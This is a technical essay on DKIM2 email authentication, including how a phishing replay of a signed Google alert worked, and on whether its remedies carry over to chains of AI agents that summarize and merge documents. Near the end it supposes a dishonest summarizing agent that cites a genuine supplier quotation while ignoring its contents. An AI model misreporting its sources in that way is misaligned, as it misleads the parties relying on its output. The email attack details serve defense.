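ARC gives Bob's server the list's report but not the text that the list checked. DKIM2, a proposed successor to DKIM, lets the server recover that text. Levine (2025) told the IETF's DKIM working group that the plan was for intermediaries "to show their work so you don't have to trust them". An intermediary that edits a message adds instructions for turning its copy back into the one it received. Bob's server can follow those instructions to recover Alice's 12 lines and then check the bank's signature itself.

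Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang (2025), in *DKIM2*, name three problems that frustrate mail operators. A signed message may contain no evidence that it was meant for the address that received it, an error report can go to a domain that never handled the message, and nobody can tell what a forwarder or mailing list changed. The same three engineers, who work for Fastmail, Yahoo and Google, are writing the specification, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026). Revision 09, dated November 1, 2026, is a draft that the working group may still change.

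### Two new header fields

A `Message-Instance` field describes one version of the message. It contains a hash of the header and a hash of the body and, if an intermediary changed something, a recipe for rebuilding the version before. A `DKIM2-Signature` field records one transfer, including the addresses on the envelope. After passing through the list, Alice's message has two of each:

```
Message-Instance: m=1; h=sha256:Vt5cNa...:Gq2xLe...
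DKIM2-Signature: i=1; m=1; t=1794303000; d=bank.example;
    mf=<alice@bank.example>; rt=<team@lists.example>;
    s=nov2026:rsa-sha256:Kd8wPz...

Message-Instance: m=2; h=sha256:e9RmYo...:Uc6tBj...;
    r={"h":{"subject":[{"d":["Budget"]}]},"b":[{"c":[1,12]}]}
DKIM2-Signature: i=2; m=2; t=1794303042; d=lists.example;
    mf=<team-admin@lists.example>; rt=<bob@univ.example>;
    s=dk26:rsa-sha256:Zb3hQs...; f=exploded
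```

The hashes and signatures are invented and shortened. In a real message, the values of `mf=`, `rt=` and `r=` are in base64, which represents any data using ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. The recipe above has 55 characters and becomes 76 in base64.

| Tag in `DKIM2-Signature` | Content |
|---|---|
| `i=` | position of this signature in the chain |
| `m=` | number of the newest `Message-Instance` at the time of signing |
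| `t=` | time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `mf=` | return address given in MAIL FROM |
| `rt=` | recipient address or addresses given in RCPT TO |
| `nd=` | domain that must sign next, used in place of `mf=` and `rt=` when a forwarder receives mail under one domain and sends it under another |
| `d=` | signing domain |
| `s=` | key selector, algorithm and signature value |
| `f=` | flags, such as "exploded" for a message sent on to several addresses |

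An intermediary that changes nothing adds only a signature, so `i=` can be higher than `m=`. A receiver can compare the two numbers to work out which domain introduced each version.

The signature covers the `Message-Instance` and `DKIM2-Signature` fields added so far, and the text only through the hashes. The list's edits therefore do not invalidate the bank's signature, which still matches the first `Message-Instance`. But Bob's server has to rebuild version 1 to recover the text the bank signed.

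Unlike a DKIM signature, the DKIM2 header hash covers every field except those on a fixed list, such as "Received", "Authentication-Results" and names beginning with "X-". ARC can fail to detect an intermediary adding a Reply-To field with an attacker's address. Under DKIM2, the header hash would no longer match unless the intermediary declared the addition.

### Rebuilding Alice's message

A recipe is a small piece of JSON, a common text format for structured data. Its `h` part restores header fields, and its `b` part restores the body. If either part is missing, the corresponding part of the message did not change.

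| Element | Instruction |
|---|---|
| `{"c":[1,12]}` | copy lines 1 to 12 of the current body |
| `{"d":["Budget"]}` | insert this text |
| `{"u":[...]}` | insert text that is not valid UTF-8, the usual character encoding |
| `"list-id":[]` | remove every header field with this name |
| `"b":null` | the previous body cannot be rebuilt |

Copy steps must move forward through the text without overlapping, so an intermediary that moves a paragraph has to write that paragraph out in the recipe.

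The list's recipe follows these rules. Its field name is in lower case, and DKIM2 signs that field. Each step has exactly one key. The inserted subject contains no line break, and the copy step has two whole numbers in ascending order.

Bob's server uses it as follows:

1. It hashes the message it received, with 15 lines and the subject "[team] Budget", and compares the results with the hashes in version 2. It also verifies the list's signature.
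2. It replaces the subject with "Budget", copies lines 1 to 12 of the body and leaves out lines 13 to 15, which are the footer.
3. It hashes the rebuilt message and compares the results with the hashes in version 1.
4. It fetches the bank's key and verifies the first signature.
5. It checks that the author's address in the header From belongs to the domain that made the first signature. Both are bank.example.

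If the timestamps and envelope addresses are also valid, the message passes, and Clayton and colleagues call it "fully verified". Bob's server has confirmed that the bank signed these 12 lines, and it did not have to rely on the list's report. The server may accept the message after a quick check of the newest two fields and do the remaining checks later.

Most lists add fields with their name and an unsubscribe address, so a real recipe would usually have a few more entries. A list can also still replace Alice's address with one of its own to satisfy DMARC. *DKIM2 Best Practices* (Herr, 2026) recommends this for authors whose domains have a DMARC record. The recipe then contains her original address. DKIM2 requires the list's domain to match the new address and the bank's domain to match the old one, so Bob's server can still tell where the message came from.

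The recipe also lets a receiver distinguish two edits that look the same under ARC. Suppose the alumni server forwards the list's copy to Bob, and line 7 contains the travel budget.

| What the alumni server does | Body recipe it adds | Result at Bob's server |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a notice at the end | `[{"c":[1,15]}]` | pass, with the notice identified |
| Changes 9,000 to 90,000 | `[{"c":[1,6]},{"d":["Travel: 9,000"]},{"c":[8,15]}]` | pass, with the old figure recovered |
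| Changes the figure but declares only a notice | `[{"c":[1,15]}]` | fail, because the rebuilt text has the wrong hash |

Vittorio Moccia objected that several dishonest intermediaries could work together to forge a consistent set of recipes. Gondwana (2026) replied that nobody can lie about the changes they made without breaking the hash function. He conceded that a person who controls several domains in a row can lie about which of them made a change, but said that person cannot make it appear to come from a domain outside that group. His argument holds as long as every change has a recipe that rebuilds the earlier text.

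Falsely reporting a DMARC pass works against ARC but fails against DKIM2 for a similar reason. An attacker at relay.example can sign any report, but the first signature on a message displaying Alice's address must come from a domain that matches hers.

### Matching each sender to an earlier recipient

DKIM2 also records where each system sent the message. If Bob subscribed with his old address at alumni.example, the chain has three signatures:

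| Signature | Sender, `mf=` | Recipient, `rt=` |
|---|---|---|
| `i=1`, bank.example | alice@bank.example | team@lists.example |
| `i=2`, lists.example | team-admin@lists.example | bob@alumni.example |
| `i=3`, alumni.example | forward@alumni.example | bob@univ.example |

After the first hop, each sender's domain must match a recipient's domain from the previous hop or be a subdomain of it. Here lists.example and alumni.example each appear first as a recipient and then as a sender. The signing domain in `d=` must equal the sender's domain or be its parent. Bob's server also compares the newest `mf=` and `rt=` with the addresses in the SMTP commands, including the part before the "@". Together, these rules turn the signatures into a chain of custody, in which each party after the first signs as a recipient of the previous party's message.

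Plain forwarding does not meet these rules. If the alumni server keeps the list's return address, the domain in its `mf=` is lists.example, which doesn't match the previous recipient's domain, alumni.example. The alumni server has to use its own return address, as some forwarders already do under SRS. A relay that doesn't change the addresses or the text doesn't need to add a signature.

Some organizations receive mail under one domain and send it under another. Suppose the alumni office hires a company that uses mailhost.example to forward its mail. The company can add one signature with `d=alumni.example` and `nd=mailhost.example`, then a second with `d=mailhost.example` and the real envelope addresses. With the `nd=` tag, the company doesn't have to record an imaginary transfer between the two domains. The company needs a signing key for alumni.example, so the alumni office has to authorize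 the arrangement in its DNS.

Error reports travel back along the same chain. If univ.example cannot deliver the message after accepting it, it sends a report to the alumni server. That server can undo its own changes, delete its own signature and pass the report to the list without revealing Bob's new address. The list can then handle the failure without forwarding the report to Alice. Since the return address has to match the signing domain, a forger can't direct these reports to a bystander.

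### Null recipes

A recipe that undoes an added footer is short because the receiver only has to leave the footer out, but a recipe that undoes a deletion has to contain the deleted text. Some intermediaries, such as security filters that remove malware, can't or won't supply that text. They can add a null recipe, `{"b":null}`, to declare that they changed the body and that the receiver can't rebuild the previous version.

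Suppose the alumni office's filter rewrites every link in Alice's message and uses a null recipe. Bob's server can still verify that alumni.example signed the text that arrived. It can also verify the signatures by the bank and the list, since they cover only the two kinds of DKIM2 field. But it can't match either of those signatures to a body, so it can't tell what text the bank or the list signed.

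A message with a null recipe is no longer fully verified, and the check ends in a permanent error. The receiver may accept the message but isn't allowed to forward it to another system without an arrangement with that system. A later intermediary can't repair the chain. Clayton and colleagues expect null recipes only where whoever makes the change has a contract with the next recipient, and they warn that forwarding any further "could be unsuccessful".

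Null recipes apply only to the body. An early revision allowed them for header fields too, but revision 03 removed that option, so an intermediary must always declare any changes it makes to the subject or the author's address.

### Two ways out for heavy modifiers

An intermediary that makes large changes can become the originator of a new message. For example, a list that turns a week of posts into a digest can discard the old DKIM2 fields and start again at `i=1`. It must then put its own address in the header From, because the displayed author must match the first signer. Bob sees a message from lists.example, which has taken responsibility for all of it. A summary or translation shares so few lines with its source that its recipe would have to contain nearly the whole source. This limit also matters for AI agents.

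For an outgoing filter, the bank can use an easier version of this option by giving the filter's operator a signing key for bank.example. The filter then makes its changes before the first signature, so a receiver has no earlier signed version to restore.

The alternative is for the receiver to trust the modifying system by contract. If univ.example pays a company to filter its incoming mail, it can configure its server to accept the company's checks of the earlier signatures. Gondwana and colleagues therefore see no need to undo such a filter's changes, but they still want a record of which system made them. The IETF's *DKIM2 Motivation* (2024) explained that the choice depends largely on position, because a system that changes messages heavily can sign first if it is near the start of a message's journey but has to rely on trust if it is near the end.

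The alumni office trusts its filter in the middle, but univ.example has no contract with either. The office can stop rewriting links in mail it forwards, send the message under its own address, or persuade univ.example to make an exception. Otherwise, Bob may not get the message.

### Replay

DKIM does not prevent replay, in which someone resends a validly signed message to people its signer never meant to reach. Attackers use replay to benefit from the signer's good reputation.

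Abnormal AI's *Replay, Reuse, and Rob* (2025) describes a case in which the attackers got Google to write and sign the phishing message for them. Google lets people register an app that can ask for access to a user's account, and sends a security alert when a user grants it. According to Abnormal AI, the attack had three steps:

1. The attacker opened a Gmail account and registered an app. In place of a name, the attacker entered a warning about a subpoena with a link to a page hosted by Google.
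2. The attacker gave the app access to their own account. Google sent the attacker a signed alert that contained the app's "name".
3. The attacker forwarded the alert, unaltered, to the victims through another company's mail service.

EasyDMARC's *Google Spoofed Via DKIM Replay Attack* examined a copy of a spoofed email that reached a Gmail inbox with Google's DKIM signature intact. DMARC passed because that signature was still valid, and SPF also passed at early hops. Nick Johnson, a security researcher who received a copy, wrote that "Gmail displays it without any warnings" (quoted by Paubox).

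Under DKIM2, Google's signature would name the attacker's Gmail address in `rt=`. A victim's server would find a different address in the RCPT TO command, so the check would fail. The attacker could try to add a second signature, but the sender it names would have to match gmail.com, and the attacker doesn't have Google's key. Forwarding the message through Gmail would work, but Google could then see and limit the forwarding.

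An attacker who receives the alert at their own domain can validly sign the second hop and send the alert on, but their domain is then in the chain. If they send it to more than one address, they also have to set the "exploded" flag. Honest mailing lists set this flag too, so that later receivers can expect many copies and see where the copying took place.

A large provider can look for attackers who leave the flag out by storing the hashes of each message's first version and checking whether the same pair arrives repeatedly through an intermediary. Repeated copies without the flag suggest a replay. Gondwana claims "100% certainty" about which domain split a message into copies, provided that everyone involved supports the system and the receiver has two copies to compare. A small server may receive only one copy. If the attacker has set the flag, that server has to decide whether to trust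 an unfamiliar domain that claims to run a mailing list.

DKIM2 also limits how long an attacker can use a captured message. Abnormal AI notes that attackers can replay a DKIM-signed message indefinitely. A DKIM2 message does not fully verify if any of its signatures was more than 14 days old when the receiving server accepted it. The limit would also affect a legitimate post that waits three weeks for a list moderator.

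DKIM2 combines two ideas that began as separate proposals, recording recipients and recording changes, and no longer depends on ARC. *Replay Resistant Authenticated Receiver Chain* (Chuang and Gondwana, 2024) proposed that senders name and sign every recipient, as an addition to ARC. Its design tolerated changes to the text but did not record how to reverse them. The paper referred to a different draft by Chuang, on mailing list modifications, for recovering an author's address after a list had rewritten it.

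### Malicious modification

Larry Smith described a different attack in an April 2025 message to the working group's mailing list. In Smith's example, the attacker subscribes to a political party's newsletter, replaces the donation links in an issue, records the changes correctly, signs the result and sends it to a list of victims. Their servers can undo the changes and verify the party's signature, but the victims see the attacker's links under the party's name.

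Clayton agreed that this was possible but replied that the attacker's signature acknowledges the changes, so receivers can lower the reputation of the attacker's domain without lowering the party's. The protocol has no way to determine whether a change is harmful, "nor can there be" one.

Smith answered that attackers work hard to obtain large numbers of domains and throw them away after use, so learning which domain was responsible for the last attack often doesn't help with the next one. He also doubted that readers would notice the altered links before it was too late. In his second reply, Clayton said that a reputation system may give little trust to a brand-new domain that has altered someone else's mail.

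Another participant thought this led back to ARC, where the receiver has to trust that changes are harmless, and asked whether DKIM2's record could show which changes were evil. Levine answered by citing RFC 3514, an April Fools' joke in which attackers label their own traffic as evil. Kucherawy said he could find a way to abuse every kind of change the participant had suggested as acceptable, and that choosing which to accept was a matter of reducing risk.

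For example, `[{"c":[1,12]}]` is the correct recipe both for the unsubscribe footer the list added to Alice's message and for an added line that asks Bob to pay into a new account. A receiver that accepts any message whose body recipe only removes lines at the end would accept both, so it has to read the added text to tell them apart. DKIM2 makes that easier because the receiver knows exactly which lines are new and which domain added them, and can scan those lines separately. As Smith points out, this won't stop an attacker with a new domain if the receiver accepts every message that passes. Clayton and colleagues now state in the specification that a pass doesn't mean the declared changes are benign.

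Smith had also expected senders to overuse a flag for asking intermediaries not to modify a message. Clayton noted at the time that honoring it would be up to each receiver. Revision 07 removed that flag, along with one for asking intermediaries not to send out multiple copies.

### Moccia's case against body recipes

*A Deployment Profile for DKIM2 via Milter Interface* (Moccia, 2026) supports the chain of custody but proposes making body recipes optional. Its "core" version would keep the signed envelope addresses, the declared header changes and a new body hash at each hop. Operators could add it through the milter interface, a standard way of attaching filters to mail servers, without changing the servers themselves.

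One of his objections is that when a list removes an attachment, the recipe has to carry it in the message header, which defeats the purpose of removing it. Postfix, a common mail server, limits a single header field to 102,400 bytes by default. A 60-kilobyte photograph would exceed that limit after the two rounds of base64 encoding it needs. The working group considered other places for the removed text, but readers would see an extra attachment, and the hidden areas of a MIME message do not exist in mail with only one part.

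Moccia reports that Allen Robinson of Google confirmed at an April 2026 meeting that Google Workspace removes attachments in production. DKIM2's designers had proposed hashing each part of a message separately, so that a receiver could skip a missing attachment and still check the rest. The specification's lead author later called this "super expensive" and "not worth the candle".

Recipes can also defeat the purpose of a change. If a filter deletes a customer's account number from a message, a recipe would put the number back into the header, where every later recipient could decode it. A recipe from an encryption gateway would similarly expose the text the gateway had encrypted. Such systems need null recipes, and Moccia adds that operators subject to European data protection law should check whether they may circulate removed personal data at all.

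Moccia also worries about processing time, since an attacker can send deliberately complicated recipes. He calculates that at 50,000 messages per second, one extra millisecond per message would occupy 50 processor cores. He assumed the millisecond figure and acknowledges that nobody has measured the overhead across representative mail. The specification sets no limit on complexity, but it lets receivers refuse recipes they consider too complex.

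Moccia's strongest evidence comes from two companies with opposite demands. Philip Guenther of Proofpoint said that for customers of its security filters, making changes reversible was "the opposite of a goal". He said the company would use null recipes where necessary and would not follow a specification that didn't allow them. Robinson objected to null recipes because they "reintroduce the concept of trust to DKIM2". Moccia concludes that the designers can't satisfy both companies, because banning null recipes would exclude major filters, and allowing them would bring back the need for trust that recipes were meant to remove.

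The conflict is real, but it matters less when a filter is the last stop before the mailbox, because the filter's customer has already chosen to trust it. Moccia accepts that recipes work for subject tags and footers, which he considers of little forensic value. These are the edits that have broken authentication on mailing lists since 2014. Under his core version, Bob's server would detect that the alumni server changed the body, but could not distinguish an added notice from an altered travel budget.

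## Does the email precedent hold for AI agents?

When a mailing list adds a footer to a message, DKIM2 lets the recipient's server remove it in one step by copying everything else. An AI agent that summarizes three documents may not keep a single line of them. Email's remedies may therefore rely on the original text surviving mostly intact, which may not happen in a chain of agents.

A more detailed version of the three-agent example can test this. Three suppliers each send research.example a 12-line quotation for a pump. The agent there joins the quotations end to end and passes on all 36 lines. An agent at summary.example condenses them into two lines, and an agent at orders.example reads those and orders 50 pumps.

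### Six premises

Anyone who treats email as a precedent for such chains relies on six premises:

1. Independent parties handle the content.
2. A signature by the first party fails once a later party edits the text.
3. Most edits are small enough to describe.
4. Each version of the text has one predecessor.
5. The text has a named author to check against.
6. The results of checks travel apart from the text.

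The first two premises, independent handling and broken signatures, create the problem, and the others make email's remedies possible. A recipe works only if the edits are small and there is a single earlier version to restore. DMARC and DKIM2 need a displayed author whose domain they can compare with a signature. ARC needs a place outside the text to record its results. If only the first two premises hold for agents, operators can expect email's failures but can't simply adopt its remedies.

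### The problem carries over

In the example, three companies and three suppliers handle the content, and orders.example cannot inspect the servers of summary.example, just as Bob's university cannot inspect those of a mailing list. Zeng (2026) notes in *Faithful, Not Corrective* that when a chain combines models from several vendors, the text message is the only interface a designer can specify.

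Companies in an agent chain are more likely to have an existing relationship than mail server operators are. A firm that calls another firm's paid agent has an account there and probably a contract. But a contract usually covers only companies that deal with each other directly. Orders.example may have a contract with summary.example but not with research.example or the suppliers.

The problem of broken signatures carries over too, because changing signed content changes its hash. If a supplier signs its quotation, the signature verifies at research.example, and also at summary.example if research.example passes on the file unaltered. It can't verify the two-line summary, which has a different hash. A faithful translation breaks the signature just as a summary with the wrong price does. A mail forwarder can avoid the problem by leaving the message unchanged, but a summarizing agent has to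 change the text.

### A recipe for a two-line summary

Suppose for now that only one supplier has replied, with this text:

```
Quotation for pump P20
Price: 180 each
Minimum order: 50
Stock: 400
Delivery: may take 2 weeks
Warranty: 1 year
Noise: 48 dB
Weight: 6 kg
Power: 90 W
Returns: within 30 days
Valid until: 31 December
Contact: sales@pumps.example
```

The agent at summary.example reduces it to two lines:

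```
Pump P20 costs 180, with a minimum order of 50.
Delivery takes 2 weeks.
```

No line of the quotation is still there to copy, so a DKIM2 recipe has to write out all 12:

```
{"b":[{"d":["Quotation for pump P20","Price: 180 each",
"Minimum order: 50","Stock: 400","Delivery: may take 2 weeks",
"Warranty: 1 year","Noise: 48 dB","Weight: 6 kg","Power: 90 W",
"Returns: within 30 days","Valid until: 31 December",
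"Contact: sales@pumps.example"]}]}
```

The quotation is 240 bytes, counting line endings, and the summary is 74. Without the line breaks added here for display, the recipe has 267 characters, or 356 in base64, so it is longer than the text it restores.

Orders.example could follow this recipe to recover the quotation and verify the supplier's signature. But the recipe would be the same if the summary gave the price as 18 instead of 180. When a mailing list adds a footer, the recipe isolates three new lines, which a filter can scan. The summary is entirely new text, so its recipe amounts to an attached copy of the source, and orders.example still has to read both texts and compare them. If several agents in a row rewrite the text completely, the message has to carry every earlier version.

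Reordering also makes a DKIM2 recipe long. In one task from *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), models split an organization's ledger into separate files by expense category and then merge the files back together in date order. No entry has to change, but a recipe for the merge would still have to write out most of the entries, because its copy steps can't go back to an earlier line.

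Some agents make small edits, such as correcting spelling or changing a few lines of a program. These edits leave most of the text in place, so a recipe would suit them well. Programmers already keep line-by-line records of such changes. Premise 3 therefore holds for these agents, but not for those that summarize, translate or reorganize text.

### How far a text drifts

If models rewrote texts faithfully, orders.example would have less need for the original. Two experiments from 2026 that measured how much content survives repeated processing had very different results.

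Zeng wrote briefs that each contained 12 invented facts, such as a deadline or the name of the person in charge. Each agent in the chain saw only the previous agent's message and had to pass on everything in it. After six hops, a grader model answered 12 questions from the last message alone. Zeng repeated this with five message formats, from free prose to structured data.

Laban and colleagues took real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, cooking and programming. They told a model to transform a document and then, in a new session, to reverse the transformation. A perfect model would return the original. After ten round trips, or 20 steps, a program scored how similar the result was to the original.

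| Task | Model | Steps | Content kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on 12 facts | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 97% to 100%, depending on format |
| Pass on 12 facts | Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model | 6 | 61% to 82%, depending on format |
| Transform a document and reverse it | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 81% |
| Transform a document and reverse it | Claude 4.6 Opus | 20 | 73% |
| Transform a document and reverse it | GPT 5.4 | 20 | 72% |

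The percentages are only roughly comparable, since one experiment counted facts and the other measured similarity. Zeng attributes the contrast with other studies to the task, arguing that content collapses when the model is weak or when agents have to transform the content, not simply because it passes through many agents. A summarizing agent transforms its input by design, so the document-editing results are probably the better guide to the example, even though none of those tasks was a plain summary.

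The 19 models in the document experiment lost, on average, half the content after 20 steps. Newer models probably lose less. Laban and colleagues report that the share OpenAI's models kept rose from 15% to 72% in 16 months. Giving the models tools to read and write files and run code did not help, and GPT 5.4 kept slightly less with them.

About 80% of the total loss came from occasional large failures, in which a document lost at least ten points in one round trip. GPT 5.4 had at least one such failure in 14% of runs after one round trip and in 55% after ten. A company that tests an agent on a few short jobs may therefore see near-perfect work and give the agent a better reputation than it deserves. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly corrupted it, which is harder to notice.

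A chain that preserves content well also preserves errors. In another test with the very small model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a false one after the third hop. The false name survived the remaining three hops in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, and structured formats preserved the error as faithfully as they preserved correct facts. The false name had no detectable effect on the other 11 facts.

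Counting facts misses some subtle changes. The supplier wrote that delivery "may take 2 weeks", and the summary above turned this into a plain statement. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested for such shifts by having five models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports. A separate model judged which version sounded more certain, and its judgments matched the consensus of human raters better than the average individual rater's did. Claude 4.5 (H) raised the certainty in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. In one example, another of the five models presented a lung disease as the explanation when the report had mentioned it only as a possible one.

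Older and smaller models could change a story beyond recognition. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng et al., 2025) describes one that translated a news item into Thai and back 100 times. By the end, a lorry driver who had to pay a fine had become a small car that received compensation. Making the output less random and the instructions stricter reduced these changes.

### Three documents, one text

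With all three quotations, research.example passes on 36 lines. Each quotation is still there word for word, so a recipe for recovering any one of them is short:

| Quotation | Recipe for its body |
|---|---|
| A | `[{"c":[1,12]}]` |
| B | `[{"c":[13,24]}]` |
| C | `[{"c":[25,36]}]` |

DKIM2 has no place for three such recipes. Clayton and colleagues number the versions of a message 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each recipe restores only the version before it. A message with two versions of the same number does not fully verify. The 36 lines have three predecessors, so their history is a graph instead of a line:

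```
quotation A --+
quotation B --+--> 36 lines --> 2 lines --> order
quotation C --+
```

A mailing list digest also has several predecessors, and DKIM2 treats it as a new message with no history. That is acceptable for a digest because Bob can still read the posts in it, but orders.example receives two lines with no recognizable quotations.

A graph also takes more work to check. After three rounds of merging, in which each agent combines three texts from the previous round, the final text can depend on 27 sources, each with its own signature and key.

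Suppose the signatures on quotations A and B verify and the one on C does not. If the two-line summary recommends supplier C's pump, the valid signatures from A and B are of little use. Orders.example would need information about which source each sentence relies on, and a list of three results doesn't contain it.

DKIM2's defense against replay is also harder to apply to agents. Each supplier can name research.example as the recipient of its quotation, just as Alice's bank names the mailing list. But agents also read web pages, which anyone can fetch and which name no recipient, so a receiver has no named recipient to compare with its own address.

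### No header From

The two lines that reach orders.example have no equivalent of email's From header, which DMARC checks. Several parties could fill such a field.

| Possible author | What a matching signature would show |
|---|---|
| One of the suppliers | It wrote a quotation, but not the summary |
| research.example | It collected the quotations and passed them on |
| summary.example | It wrote the two lines, but did not originate the facts in them |
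| The customer who wanted the pumps | It asked for an order, but may not have seen any of the texts |

A standard could require a field for any of these, but its designers would have to decide which one the receiver most needs to check. An agent that is about to spend money may need to check more than one.

Two papers on the website of DigiCert, which issues digital certificates, treat the operator of the connecting agent as the identity to check. In the first, *Leveraging DMARC in the Context of the Modern AI and MCP-Enabled Enterprise*, Amoroso and Garcia-Tobar (2026) write that DMARC's principles "translate naturally" to communication between agents. They want standards bodies and vendors to develop a "DMARC for agents", with signed messages, domain-based identities and policies for messages that fail authentication. They accept that DMARC alone would not be enough, because agents also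 need controls such as limited permissions and continuous monitoring.

The second paper, *The Domain Is the Root of Trust*, describes a DigiCert product. Dickson, Rodriguez and Trinidad (2026), writing for the market research firm IDC, say DigiCert's model "maps directly onto DMARC". A company lists its authorized agents and their permissions in the DNS. When an agent connects to another company's gateway, the gateway looks up that record and checks whether DigiCert signed the agent's credential, whether the credential is valid and current, and whether the request is within the agent's permissions. If any check fails, the gateway ends the session.

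Both papers have links to companies that would profit from this approach. Garcia-Tobar founded ValiMail, which sells DMARC services, and is a strategic advisor to DigiCert. The product in the IDC paper accepts only credentials that DigiCert has signed, and it runs on DigiCert's own DNS service. Requiring DigiCert's signature also departs from DKIM, which needs no certificate authority. IDC published the paper through its research service, and Dickson and colleagues do warn buyers that DNS records can go out of date as a company adds agents and that overly broad permissions defeat the control. Owners of SPF records have had the same problem with broad permissions for years.

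Despite the commercial interest behind it, the proposal would be useful. In the example, it would let orders.example confirm that the agent connecting to it belongs to summary.example, which plain text can't show. But this is like a message sent directly from the bank to Bob's university, a case that SPF, DKIM and DMARC already handle well. Neither paper addresses what happens when one agent rewrites another's output. The IDC paper predicts that the approach will develop as DMARC did, from concept to RFC 7489. During that development, in April 2014, strict DMARC policies broke mailing lists.

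### Check results inside the text

Email stores the results of authentication checks in header fields, separate from the text that people read and edit, so a mailing list can add a footer without changing those results.

A language model usually receives its instructions, its sources and any remarks about them as one text. If research.example writes "The signature on this quotation did not verify" above quotation C, that sentence becomes part of the text the next agent summarizes. Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that ordinary summaries can drop the note that a claim was unverified, and recommends attaching that status to the claim as structured data.

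Operators could make this premise true by having the software around the model keep the results in a separate record and copy them from hop to hop without passing them through the model. Keeping the results attached to the right claims is harder. "Delivery takes 2 weeks" may come from quotation A, from C or from both. The summarizing agent would have to state which source it used for each sentence, and orders.example would have to trust that statement, since no signature check can confirm it.

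### Sign as author or rely on a contract

Under DKIM2, a system that heavily modifies a message can either sign as the originator of a new message or rely on a contract. An AI agent that rewrites content can also do either.

If summary.example signs as the author, it takes responsibility for the two lines and cites its inputs by their hashes. Its record could look like this, with invented values:

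```
text:      sha256:Nf7kQa...
author:    summary.example
inputs:    sha256:Ht2mVx...   (quotation A)
           sha256:Bs9pLr...   (quotation B)
           sha256:Wc4dJy...   (quotation C)
signature: Pz5gTu...
```

An agent that signs as author doesn't claim that its output is the original message. This is more honest than what ARC permits, because Gondwana and colleagues object that an intermediary under ARC can make massive changes and still claim that the message is the original. The record also stays short however long the documents are, and it can represent the graph because it can list any number of inputs.

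But the suppliers' signatures show only that the quotations are genuine, not that the summary follows from them. A hash does not contain the document, so orders.example can check a citation only if it gets the document from somewhere else. The list of inputs is the signer's own statement, much like a result an ARC sealer reports. A dishonest agent could cite a genuine quotation from a respected supplier and ignore its contents. Orders.example would again have to judge whether to believe an intermediary, which is the problem ARC could not solve between strangers.

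Under a contract, orders.example pays summary.example for accurate summaries and accepts them without checking the sources. If a summary causes a loss, the contract may entitle orders.example to compensation. Many companies already treat mail filters this way. But the contract covers only those two companies, so if orders.example passes the summary to another company, that company needs its own reason to trust it. A group of 100 companies that may all exchange work would need 4,950 such agreements, one for each pair, whereas email needs none.

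| Event | Summary signed as author | Summary trusted by contract |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets the price wrong | orders.example can find out if it obtains the quotation and compares | orders.example may find out when the bill arrives |
| The agent also reads a fourth document and does not list it | the record looks complete | orders.example has no record of any source |
| orders.example passes the summary to a stranger | the stranger can see who wrote it and what it cites | the stranger has no contract to rely on |

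Orders.example could require by contract that summary.example sign its summaries, list every input and keep copies of the documents for a year. Orders.example would then have evidence if the companies later disagreed about what the agent had read.

### Chains inside one company

One reply to these objections is that many agent chains run inside a single company, the setting where Adams and Levine found ARC useful. If the three agents in the example belonged to departments of one company, it could keep all their logs, compare any summary with its sources and find out which agent changed what. It would also know which software each agent runs.

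This is right, but it drops the premise that independent parties handle the content. When one firm runs all the agents, ordinary logs and access controls do much of what signatures do between independent parties, so the firm has less need of the email precedent.

The quotations also still come from three outside suppliers, so the firm has to check them when they arrive, as Bob's server checks mail from the bank. Common ownership doesn't stop agents from losing or changing content either. This happened in the experiments described above, even though one research team ran every step and no agent was dishonest. A log would show at which step it happened only if someone compared the versions.

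### Keeping the originals

A better reply is that agents don't have to carry the originals. A mail server may see a message only once and has to judge it from its contents. An agent can fetch documents, so research.example could store the three quotations and let later agents retrieve them. Those agents could use the hashes in the summary's record to check whether a retrieved file is the one the summary cites, so long recipes would be unnecessary.

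*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) provides evidence that access to the record also improves the rewriting itself. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules, which agents had to work out by playing. A single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In a chain of eight agents, each played one round and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain had typically reached the level that a single agent reached after about four.

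Liu then let the writer of each note read the full record of earlier rounds, while the next agent still received only 300 characters. On the ten games where the chain had lost most, this raised gpt-6.1-sol's average score from 1.65 to 3.47 out of 5, recovering 70% of the loss relative to the agent that remembered everything, which scored 4.24. A stronger model, gpt-6-astra, recovered 82%, but a weaker one recovered only 40%. Asking for a different kind of note, such as a list of confirmed and open points, made little difference. So for the stronger models, most of the loss came from summarizing earlier summaries, not from the length limit.

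The games are artificial, and Liu does not claim that losses of the same size occur in real work. The results still support the practical advice to keep the raw record and write each new summary from it instead of from the last summary. In the example, summary.example should work from the quotations, even if another agent has already condensed them.

Storage raises problems that email's designers did not have to consider. Someone has to keep the files for as long as a dispute might arise. Suppliers may not want a competitor's ordering agent to read their quotations, and a web page may change after an agent has read it, so a link can't replace a stored copy. If orders.example fetches the quotations, it also has to do the reading that it paid summary.example to do. It might check only orders above a certain amount, or a random sample of the rest. Even then, a person or another model has to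 judge whether two lines fairly summarize 36, and that judgment can be wrong in a way that a hash comparison can't.

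## Signed chains proposed for agents, tested against email's failures

The companies in the pump example would probably connect their agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), or both. MCP, from Anthropic, connects an agent to tools and data sources. A2A, from Google, carries messages and tasks between agents. Both protocols are widely used and have rules for who may connect, but neither provides a signature over the text that agents pass along. Four designs from 2026 would add signed records of who delegated a task, what text an agent produced, what an agent did, or which changes a rule allowed.

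### What MCP and A2A protect now

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the fifth release of MCP on July 28 and reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of its software kits. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients and servers should now name themselves in every request and result. Each program supplies its own name, much as anyone can put any address in an email's From header. The release also has a convention for passing on trace identifiers, which let operators match log entries from different systems. Like email's "Received" lines, these identifiers help operators find faults but carry no proof. The listed changes include no signature over messages or content.

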